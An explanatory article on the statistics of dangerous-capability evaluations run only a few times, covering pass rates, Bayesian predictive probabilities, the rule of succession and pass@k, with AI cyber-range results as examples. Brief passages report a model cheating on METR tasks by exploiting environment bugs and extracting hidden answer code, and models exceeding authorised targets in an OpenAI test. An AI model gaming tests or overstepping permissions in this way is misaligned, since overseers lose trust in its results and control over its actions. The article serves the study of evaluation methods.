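# Reporting dangerous-capability evaluations from few trials: predictive probabilities and observed pass rates

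## What do evaluation reports say when a model has been run only a few times?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a company's network or helping to make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, as do a few outside bodies, including the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government organisation. The results affect how a developer releases a model and who gets access to it. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest tier in its own risk framework. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI considers its own test results to support that rating.

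In many of these evaluations, the evaluator gives the model a task, lets it work until it succeeds or runs out of budget, and scores the outcome as a success or a failure. Each complete run is a trial. Hard tasks can take many hours, so evaluators often stop at about ten trials and report the share that succeeded, called the observed pass rate. Ten trials are too few to determine the model's true success rate precisely, though readers tend to take the observed pass rate for it. Evaluators can instead treat the true rate as unknown, use Bayes' rule to work out how plausible each possible value is given the trials, and average over those values, weighted by plausibility, to get the probability that a future attempt succeeds. This average is the predictive probability. It can differ noticeably from the observed pass rate after ten trials, but the difference would be negligible after thousands.

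### Counts from three cyber ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must work through without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failures averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

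A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved at a different point in training). Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's counts of 6 successes in 10 attempts on "The Last Ones" and 3 in 10 on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model, including the earlier version, had completed before. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that partners also received the newer checkpoint, so these counts describe a model that people outside Anthropic were using.

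"Zero Energy" is a harder range. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it stronger security controls and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 attempts and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended.

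The third model in that test, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved the range. Thesis9 and EconoTimes both report this, but neither gives the number of attempts. Two failures would be weak evidence that the model cannot do the task, and twelve would be considerably stronger evidence, but the reported pass rate would be 0% in both cases.

### What ten trials can tell

An evaluator wants to know the model's success rate, *p*, which is the share of trials the model would pass in the long run if the task were repeated under the same conditions. Those conditions include the model's tools, instructions and budget, so a success rate belongs to the model together with all three. For example, AISI gave each attempt at "The Last Ones" a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising when the budget ran out, so a larger budget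 would probably have meant a higher *p*. According to Thesis9, AISI also allows that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The evaluator cannot observe *p* directly, so the natural guess is the observed pass rate *s*/*n*, from *s* successes in *n* trials. A plug-in estimate is this pass rate treated as if it were the true rate, or any number calculated by treating it that way. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the plug-in estimate is 12/12, or 100%. Taken literally, this means that the model would succeed on every future attempt. But a model with a true success rate of 90% would also pass all twelve trials about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

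The noise is worse in the middle of the scale. Suppose a model's true success rate on some range is 30%, and it is run ten times with independent outcomes. The chance that all ten trials fail is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The chance of exactly one success is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or 12.1%, since the success could come in any of the ten trials. The evaluator therefore sees at most one success about 15% of the time. The chance of five or more successes is also about 15%. So about 30% of such evaluations would end with a pass rate of 10% or lower, or of 50% or higher. Only 27% would end with exactly three successes, the result that matches the true rate.

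The rise from 3 successes in 10 trials to 6 in 10 between the two versions of Mythos Preview is, by itself, weak evidence that the newer version is better. If nine successes fell at random among twenty trials, ten for each version, a split of six to three or more lopsided, in either direction, would occur 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and its success on "Cooling Tower" is separate evidence that it is.

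The usual remedy is to print a range beside the rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a procedure that covers the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For counts, the standard exact procedure is the Clopper–Pearson method. Its interval contains every value of *p* for which a count at least as high as the one observed, and a count at least as low, would each have a probability of at least 2.5%. The Clopper–Pearson intervals for AISI's counts are as follows.

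| Model | Range | Successes / trials | Observed pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 / 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 / 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 / 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 / 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
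| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 / 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

These ranges are wide and easy to misread. The 95% is how often ranges calculated this way would contain the true success rate over many experiments. It does not mean that the first version's success rate has a 95% chance of lying between 7% and 65%, though most people would read it that way.

To give a probability that *p* lies in some range, the evaluator needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible success rates, fixed before the trials are seen. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each rate then becomes more or less plausible depending on how probable the observed result would be at that rate. Three successes in ten have a probability of 27% if the true rate is 30%, 20% if it is 20%, and 12% if it is 50%, so this result makes a rate of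 30% more plausible relative to the other two. The updated distribution is called the posterior, and a range that holds 95% of it is a 95% credible interval. For 3 in 10 with a uniform prior, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 11% to 61%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the success rate lies in that range, which is how people naturally read such an interval. The standing objection to the method is that a different prior gives a different interval.

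GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is not counted in *n* because a trial is a complete run, so the record is 11 of 11. If AISI had scored that run as a failure, the pass rate would have been 92%. Leaving it out is right as long as the fault had nothing to do with how the attempt was going. Longer runs have more time to break, so if they are also more likely to fail, dropping broken runs could overstate the pass rate. The effect cannot be large with one lost run in twelve, but it could be in a series where a third of the runs crashed.

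### Why evaluators stop at ten

A single trial on a hard range can take many hours and cost hundreds of dollars. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median solve of the Zero Energy range took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in the title refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

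Halving the width of the range of plausible success rates takes roughly four times as many trials. To estimate a success rate near 30% to within five percentage points either way, an evaluator needs about 320 trials. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra that many times on one cyber range would cost about $54,000 and take almost 5,000 hours of running time, based on its median figures. For GPT-6 Astra, the totals would be about $137,000 and 13,600 hours. Failed trials can cost even more, since a model that never finds a way in may continue until it has used up its budget.

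A government institute could afford sums like these, so money is probably only part of the explanation. Time matters too. According to Constantin, the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days, from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. Half of the twelve runs lasted at least 15.4 hours and none took less than 5.3, so together they took at least 124 hours. That is more than four days, so AISI must have had several runs going at once. An evaluator who gets a model for a few days before launch, and has other ranges and models to test, will find it hard to fit in hundreds of trials on any one of them.

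AISI rationed its longest runs on "The Last Ones". It gave Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each at up to 100 million tokens, or as much as a billion tokens per model. It gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifteen attempts at up to 10 million tokens but only five at 100 million. It never ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the oldest models in the comparison, at the larger budget. With five trials, a pass rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

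Smaller tasks take fewer resources per run, but there are more of them. AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. For recent models, it averages results over five runs. It reports that Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges. That percentage pools trials on tasks of unequal difficulty, so it does not estimate a single success rate as defined above.

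### How evaluators count a success

Evaluators may report results differently even when they run the same number of trials. The simplest measure is the success rate, or pass@1, which is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Another is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Instead of a probability, some evaluators report whether the model solved each task, meaning that it succeeded at least once in *N* tries.

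The AI Security Institute report on Mythos Preview combines two of these conventions. It calls the model the first to solve "The Last Ones", a claim that a single success would have justified, and it also gives the count of 3 in 10, from which a reader can estimate pass@1. When a report states only whether the model solved the task, *N* makes a large difference. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 79% chance in thirty, so evaluators would usually report that it can't do the task if they ran five attempts and that it can if they ran thirty.

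There are good reasons for the generous conventions. An attacker who fails can often try again, and a developer that wants to rule a capability out should look for any success, however rare. Thirty failures in a row are also stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than one failure. But when a model does succeed, "solved" can mean anything from one lucky success to complete mastery. Under a rule of one success in ten tries, both versions of Mythos Preview get the same result on "The Last Ones", even though one succeeded 3 times and the other 6. AISI avoids this by printing the count, and readers can still see from "3 of 10" that the model solved the range at least once.

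What counts as a success is sometimes disputed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The choice to count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it affects *s*, *n* or both.

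### Percentages without counts

The calculations above require *n*, but evaluators often publish only a percentage. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so "in 0% of cases". That sentence does not give the number of cases. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop unless there were very few cases, but readers cannot tell how close to zero the new model's true rate is, because zero in ten and zero in ten thousand are both reported as 0%.

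Small gaps between models raise the same problem. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gives average success rates by category. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in network attack simulation and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. In evasion, which means escaping detection, they scored 52% and 51%. Irregular sensibly calls evasion "essentially unchanged", since distinguishing a one-point gap near the middle of the scale from noise at the usual 95% standard would take about 19,000 independent trials of each model. Readers can judge that gap without knowing the number of trials, but they need the number to interpret the gap between 94% and 100%, which could reflect one failure in 17 trials or sixty in 1,000.

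*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), an audit of nine documents, suggests that missing counts are common, at least where the result is a rate of harmful behaviour. *Red-teaming* means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harmful behaviour it can be made to show. Across all nine documents, only one measured outcome came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no rate of harm. None of the documents set out how far the trials depended on one another, an omission that can be as serious as missing counts. If a model refuses a hundred rewordings of one harmful request for the same reason, they carry much less information than a hundred unrelated attempts, and an interval calculated with *n* = 100 will be far too narrow. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators name their trial unit and keep single prompts apart from campaigns, in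 which an attacker makes a series of attempts.

Nine documents are a small sample, and the finding covers only rates of harm, so it doesn't measure how often evaluators omit *n* when they report that a model did well at a task. AISI's posts on its cyber ranges include such results, giving high pass rates beside the number of attempts. A missing denominator shows only that the count wasn't published, since a developer that printed a percentage must have had a count to calculate it from. Still, the omission matters most for near-zero results, because developers typically cite them as evidence that a model is safe to release, and the strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on the number of trials.

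## How is the unknown success rate averaged out to give one probability?

When a report gives both *s* and *n*, a reader can calculate the probability that the next attempt will succeed without treating *s*/*n* as the true rate. The method is easiest to follow when only two rates are possible, as in an example from Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). An urn holds two balls, each of which may be white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and gets white both times. Either both balls are white, and every draw gives white, or only one is, and each draw has a probability of 1/2 of giving white. Laplace starts with these two possibilities equally probable. Two white draws had a probability of 1 if both balls are white and 1/4 if only one is, so the all-white urn is now four times as probable as the mixed one, or 4/5 against 1/5. The probability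 that a third draw gives white is then 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, which is 9/10. The plug-in estimate, from two white balls in two draws, would be 100%.

A model's success rate could be any number between 0 and 1, so an integral replaces the sum of two terms, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

### From the counts to a probability

Suppose that a model has a success rate of *p* and that the outcome of one trial has no effect on the others. Any particular order of *s* successes and *n* − *s* failures then has a probability of *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Several orders give the same count, so the probability of *s* successes in *n* trials is

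C(*n*, *s*) × *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ,

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose which *s* of the *n* trials succeed. Statisticians call this expression the binomial likelihood when they hold the count fixed and let *p* vary. It assumes that *p* stays the same from trial to trial and that, at any given *p*, the trials are independent. An evaluator who rewrote the model's instructions after each failure would violate the assumption of a constant rate, and a model that carried notes from one run into the next would violate independence.

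The evaluator also needs a prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose height at each rate *p* is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹, where *a* and *b* can be any positive numbers. When both are 1, the curve is flat and the prior is uniform. Raising *a* relative to *b* shifts the weight towards high rates, and raising both together makes the curve narrower. Statisticians like this family mainly because it keeps the algebra easy, but it cannot represent every belief. For example, no beta distribution gives a rate of exactly zero a positive probability, so it does not suit an evaluator who thinks the model may be incapable of the task.

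By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. Both are powers of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the exponents add:

*p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹ × *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ = *p*ᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹.

The factor C(*n*, *s*) drops out because it is the same for every *p*. The right-hand side has the shape of another beta distribution, so the posterior is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*). This step assumes only the rules of probability.

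If the success rate is *p*, the next attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, provided that it takes place under the same conditions as the trials. The predictive probability is therefore the average of *p* over the posterior:

P(next attempt succeeds) = ∫₀¹ *p* × posterior(*p*) d*p*.

This average is the mean of the posterior. To calculate it, let B(*x*, *y*) stand for the area under the curve *p*ˣ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ʸ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the curve by *p* raises *x* by one, and a standard identity gives the new area: B(*x* + 1, *y*) = B(*x*, *y*) × *x*/(*x* + *y*). The mean of Beta(*x*, *y*) is the new area divided by the old one, or *x*/(*x* + *y*). Substituting *a* + *s* for *x* and *b* + *n* − *s* for *y* gives

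P(next attempt succeeds) = (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*).

The same approach works for predicting things other than successes and failures. In *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021) describe the general method, which is to find the probability of the future observation at each possible value of the unknown quantity, then average those probabilities over the posterior. They point out that the plug-in method, which uses a single estimate instead, ignores the sampling error in that estimate.

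The result looks like a pass rate, with *s* + *a* successes in *n* + *a* + *b* trials. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures to the record (neither has to be a whole number). The uniform prior adds one of each. With that prior and ten real trials, the observed pass rate gets 10/12 of the weight and the prior's average, 50%, gets the other 2/12. After a thousand trials, the prior's weight falls to 0.2%. The added trials can also be real. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), which applies this method to language models, lets the evaluator include earlier results in the prior, such as those of an older version of the same model.

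### Three counts under the uniform prior

With *a* = *b* = 1, the formula becomes (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The table shows its value for an invented record of no successes in ten trials and for two of the AI Security Institute's counts: Claude Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 on "The Last Ones" and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 in 12 on Zero Energy.

| Successes / trials | Plug-in estimate | Calculation | Predictive probability |
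|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 0% | 1/12 | 8.3% |
| 3 / 10 | 30% | 4/12 | 33.3% |
| 12 / 12 | 100% | 13/14 | 92.9% |

Each number moves towards 50%, most when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. For 3 in 10, the difference is about three percentage points, which hardly matters because the 95% credible interval runs from 11% to 61%. The other two changes matter more, because even after a dozen trials, the next attempt could have a different outcome.

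The predictive probability also differs between records with the same 0% pass rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it would be 25% after two attempts that both failed and 7.1% after twelve that all failed.

Averaging out the unknown success rate often doesn't change which model ranks first. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the posterior mean ranks models in the same order as their average scores if each model has had the same number of trials. The order can change when the trial counts differ. A model that passed 5 of 5 trials has a higher pass rate than one that passed 19 of 20, but a lower predictive probability (85.7% against 90.9%). Trial counts do differ in practice, as when AISI gave some models five long attempts at "The Last Ones" and others ten.

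The 8.3% for a model that has never succeeded comes entirely from the imaginary success that the uniform prior adds, so a different prior would give a different number. The uniform prior gives the model a 50% probability of solving the task before the first trial, which is high for a task that no model has ever solved.

### Bayes, Laplace and the rule of succession

The uniform prior goes back to Thomas Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which his friend Richard Price sent to the Royal Society in 1763, two years after Bayes died. Bayes imagines a level square table on which a ball is equally likely to come to rest anywhere. Someone throws one ball and draws a line through the point where it stops. They then throw a second ball *n* times, counting a success each time it stops on a chosen side of the line. The task is to work out where the line probably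 is from the number of successes alone. The position of the line represents the unknown success rate, and the first throw gives it a uniform prior.

Bayes took his prior from a ball thrown on a table, so he needed a reason to use it for other events about which nothing is known, such as an AI model's success in a trial. He wrote that if we know nothing about an event, we have no reason to expect any one number of successes in *n* trials more than another. The table has this property, since each count from 0 to *n* has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) before the throws begin. Bayes seems to have had doubts about this argument. According to Price, he came to think that not everyone would find the assumption reasonable, so he moved his defence of it out of the proof and into a separate note.

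The essay gives the probability that the success rate lies between any two values. In one of the examples in his appendix, Price found that if an event has happened ten times in ten trials, the chance that its rate lies between 2/3 and 16/17 is almost exactly 50%. He also warned against what is now called the plug-in estimate. He thought the observed ratio of successes to failures was a good guide when both are numerous, but "we shall be greatly deceived if we judge in this manner" when either number is small. His warning applies to a record of 12 in 12, which has no failures.

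Laplace used the posterior to predict the next outcome. Tian and colleagues trace Bayesian prediction to a paper he published in 1774. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) calls that paper the first widely read account of this kind of reasoning. Under a uniform prior, the probability of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), now known as Laplace's rule of succession. In his most famous example, Laplace counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days, each with a sunrise, and put the odds of another sunrise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one.

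Later writers ridiculed this calculation, often leaving out Laplace's next sentence, which says that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), a history of the formula, concludes that Laplace meant the number to show only how much support comes from repetition alone. An evaluator can also know more than the pass count. If a model passes 12 of 12 runs and the logs show it taking the same dependable route each time, an evaluator who has read them could reasonably go above 92.9%. An evaluator who has watched a model fail all ten trials at the first step of a long attack could reasonably go below 8.3%.

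Price also wrote about the sunrise, and his figure is easy to confuse with Laplace's. Zabell explains that Price calculated the odds that the sun's unknown rate of rising is above one half, which grow much faster than the odds of one more sunrise. With a uniform prior, GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy gives a 99.99% probability that its success rate is above 50%, but only a 92.9% probability that its next attempt will succeed. Both numbers are correct, so a report that gives either one needs to make clear which it is.

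### Why ten runs can share one unknown rate

The derivation assumed that every trial has the same success rate *p*. Nobody observes *p*, and some philosophers and statisticians have objected to assigning probabilities to something that is itself a probability. In *La prévision*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937) avoided this problem by using a condition that concerns only the outcomes. He worked with exchangeable sequences, in which the probability of a sequence depends on how many successes it contains and not on their order.

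Zabell gives an example with four trials and a uniform prior. By the rule of succession, the probability of success, failure, success, success is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, or 1/20. If the failure comes last instead, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20. The factors differ because each outcome changes the probability of the next, but the order doesn't affect the product. The failure can fall in any of four places, so the probability of exactly three successes is 4/20, or 1/5. This matches Bayes's argument about counts, because the five possible counts of successes in four trials are equally probable.

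The example also shows that exchangeable trials need not be independent. Earlier results would not help an evaluator who knew *p* predict the next one, but when *p* is unknown, each success makes another more probable. This is why an evaluator can learn something about the eleventh trial from the first ten.

De Finetti proved that if someone considers a series of trials exchangeable, however long it continues, their probabilities must be the same as if each trial were an independent draw at one unknown rate with some prior distribution. An evaluator who accepts exchangeability therefore doesn't have to defend the unknown rate as a separate assumption. The theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, so it supports the general method but not the uniform prior in particular.

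The same formula holds for a limited number of runs, so the method doesn't depend on imagining an endless series. Suppose a model will only ever run 100 times on a task, and each total from 0 to 100 successes is equally probable in advance. Given *s* successes in the first *n* runs, the probability that the next run succeeds is again (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived this result in 1799 for balls drawn from an urn without replacement, and the philosopher C. D. Broad found it again in 1918. The answer is the same whether the urn holds 100 balls or a million because, as Zabell explains, if every total is equally probable, drawing without replacement gives any sequence of outcomes the same probability as choosing a rate uniformly and running independent trials at that rate.

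An evaluator can check whether runs are exchangeable by imagining that someone shuffled their labels before the results came in. The runs are exchangeable if the shuffle would lose no information useful for predicting the outcomes. Ten runs of one version of a model with the same instructions, tools and budget should be exchangeable. A mixture of runs with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens would not be, because the runs with the larger budget are more likely to succeed.

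Runs from two versions of a model usually would not share one success rate. Pooling the two Mythos Preview records on "The Last Ones", 3 in 10 and 6 in 10, gives a predictive probability of 10/22, or 45%, while the newer checkpoint's record alone gives 7/12, or 58%. The pooled figure would be right only if the change of version made no difference to the success rate. An evaluator who thinks the two versions are similar but not identical could reasonably give the older runs partial weight.

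The future attempt must also belong to the same series as the observed ones. The 92.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra applies to a thirteenth run of AISI's test, with the safeguards off and the extra initial access. It does not estimate how often a criminal using the public version of the model would break into a real company.

### What one number cannot show

The main limitation of the method is that the predictive probability for a single further attempt does not show how uncertain the success rate is. The calculation takes that uncertainty into account, but the result is only the mean of the posterior, so two posteriors with the same mean give the same probability. With a uniform prior, 5 successes in 10 trials give 6/12 and 500 in 1,000 give 501/1,002, both exactly 50%. Yet the 95% credible interval for the success rate runs from 23% to 77% after 10 trials and from 47% to 53% after 1,000.

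*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes a consequence of this in the testing of document searches for lawsuits. Larger samples give more accurate estimates, but the estimate alone doesn't show the improvement, which removes much of the incentive to test thoroughly. A small sample can even be an advantage to people checking their own work, because it is less likely to turn up a relevant document that their search missed. The predictive probability partly corrects this problem when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%, but not when it is near the middle. A developer who wants to report a low number for a dangerous capability can report 0% after two failures by using the pass rate. With the uniform prior, the developer would have to report 25%, and would need about a hundred straight failures to get down to 1%.

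Uncertainty about the success rate affects the answer once the question involves more than one attempt. Laplace's *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781) shows this with two players, A and B, when nobody knows which is stronger. The probability that A wins a single game is 1/2, but the probability that A wins two in a row is greater than 1/4. Suppose the stronger player wins 80% of games. The probability that A wins both games is 0.64 if A is the stronger player and 0.04 if A is the weaker. These two cases are equally likely, so the overall probability is their average, 0.34. Squaring 1/2 would be right only if the players were known to be equal.

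An evaluator who wants to know about several attempts must therefore average the probability of the whole outcome, and not multiply the single-attempt number by itself. If the success rate is *p*, the probability of *j* successes in *k* future trials is C(*k*, *j*) × *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ. Multiplying this by the posterior and integrating over *p* gives the beta-binomial formula:

P(*j* successes in *k* future trials) = C(*k*, *j*) × B(*a* + *s* + *j*, *b* + *n* − *s* + *k* − *j*) / B(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*).

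When *j* and *k* are both 1, the formula reduces to (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), the result for a single attempt. Laplace derived the version with a uniform prior in the same paper, to predict the numbers of boys and girls among future births. With that prior, the beta functions simplify to ratios of whole numbers. After 3 successes in 10 trials, the probability that two further attempts both succeed is (4 × 5)/(12 × 13), or 12.8%. The probability of exactly one success is 2 × (4 × 8)/(12 × 13), or 41.0%, and the probability of none is (8 × 9)/(12 × 13), or 46.2%. Squaring the single-attempt probability of 1/3 would give 11.1% for two successes, and squaring the observed pass rate would give 9%.

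Laplace then showed that these differences almost vanish when past observations greatly outnumber future ones. After 3,000 successes in 10,000 trials, the probability that the next two attempts both succeed is 9.0%, the same as the plug-in answer to one decimal place. His birth records were large enough for the plug-in answer to be a good approximation. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities, however, usually have only about ten trials to learn from, and other people may later make thousands of attempts.

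## What changes when the model can try many times?

For an attacker who can retry after a failure, pass@*k* may matter more than the chance that any particular attempt succeeds. If the model's success rate is *p*, *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An evaluator who doesn't know *p* can average this expression over the posterior. Averaging matters more here than for a single attempt because the result depends on the posterior's spread as well as its mean, and the spread is wide after ten trials.

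### Why averaging lowers the chance of at least one success

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's success rate is either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. The mean is 30%, and a model with a rate of exactly 30% would have a pass@5 of 83.2%. But pass@5 is 41.0% at the low rate and 96.9% at the high rate, which average to only 68.9%. Raising the rate from 30% to 50% adds 14 percentage points to pass@5, which is already close to 100%, while lowering it to 10% subtracts 42.

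When *k* is 2 or more, averaging pass@*k* over the posterior for the success rate on a single try always gives a lower answer than inserting the posterior mean. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because pass@*k* rises more and more slowly as that success rate increases. The average height of such a curve over a range of values is lower than its height at the average value.

*Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) covers the same effect in safety-critical systems, where a single failure can cause an accident. A failure there has the same mathematical role as a success here, because one is enough. In the example above, the model would average 1.5 successes in five attempts, the same as if its rate were known to be 30%. But if the true rate is 50%, it will probably succeed more than once, and the extra successes do not raise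 pass@5.

Strigini and Wright prove that, for a given mean rate, the chance of at least one event over repeated attempts is highest when the rate is known exactly and lowest when it must be either 0 or 1. With a mean of 30%, pass@5 could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 83.2%, depending on the shape of the distribution. Treating the mean as the known rate is cautious because it can only overstate the danger, though they warn that it can do so by orders of magnitude. Using the observed pass rate isn't cautious in the same way, because it can be lower than the posterior mean and is zero if every trial failed.

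### Three estimates of pass@5

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on "The Last Ones". The plug-in estimate of its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a different estimate, which has become standard. They wanted pass@*k* for a set of 164 programming problems. Running *k* attempts at each problem and checking whether any succeeded would have given noisy results, so they ran 200 and counted how many groups of *k* runs contained a success. For *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is

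1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

Ten runs contain 252 possible groups of five. With seven failures, 21 of those groups contain no success, so the combinatorial estimate of the chance of at least one success in five tries is 231/252, or 91.7%.

The predictive probability follows from the rule of succession. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next attempt fails is 8/12. If it does, the record becomes 3 in 11, and the chance that the following attempt also fails is 9/13. Continuing in this way, the chance that all five fail is

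8/12 × 9/13 × 10/14 × 11/15 × 12/16 = 18.1%,

which leaves 81.9% for at least one success. Inserting the posterior mean of 1/3 would have given 86.8%, so the averaging takes off about five points.

The combinatorial estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average would approach the true pass@5 if the evaluator repeated the ten-trial evaluation many times. For a model with a true rate of 30%, it averages 83.2%, the true value, while the plug-in estimate averages only 76.0%. Jensen's inequality also explains this gap, since the observed pass rate varies between evaluations, and a low pass rate reduces the plug-in estimate more than an equally high one raises it. The uniform-prior answer averages 78.0% at that rate, so it is also biased in this sense. It is instead the probability of at least one success in the next five attempts, given the prior and the evaluator's one record.

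An unbiased estimate is most useful when an evaluator averages over many problems, as Chen and colleagues did, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. With ten trials on one task, the error can't cancel this way, and the combinatorial estimate changes sharply with each success.

| Successes in 10 trials | Plug-in pass@5 | Combinatorial pass@5 | Uniform-prior pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
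| 0 | 0% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 91.7% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 97.6% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 94.2% |

The combinatorial estimate also requires *k* to be no larger than *n*, since ten runs contain no groups of twenty. No formula gives an unbiased estimate when *k* is larger than *n*. The probability of each possible number of successes in *n* trials is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, so the average of any estimate based on those trials is too. The true pass@*k* is a polynomial of degree *k*, so the two can't match at every success rate.

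Even within that limit, the estimate becomes crude as *k* approaches *n*. With 3 successes in 10 trials, it is 100% for any *k* from 8 to 10, because any group of eight or more trials must include a success. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate is 100% if the model succeeded at least once and 0% otherwise, so it shows only whether the model ever solved the task.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) recommends the combinatorial estimate when there are at least *k* trials, and averaging over a fitted distribution of success rates when there are fewer. The paper's tests used benchmarks with many tasks, which provide the data to fit that distribution. An evaluator with a single task has to use a prior instead.

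### A hundred attempts after ten failures

Forecasts for many attempts can be extreme when the model has never succeeded. Under a uniform prior, every possible count of successes is equally probable in advance, so *n* trials all fail with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and *n* + *k* trials all fail with probability 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). If *n* trials have already failed, the chance that *k* more will also fail is the ratio of these, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). Therefore

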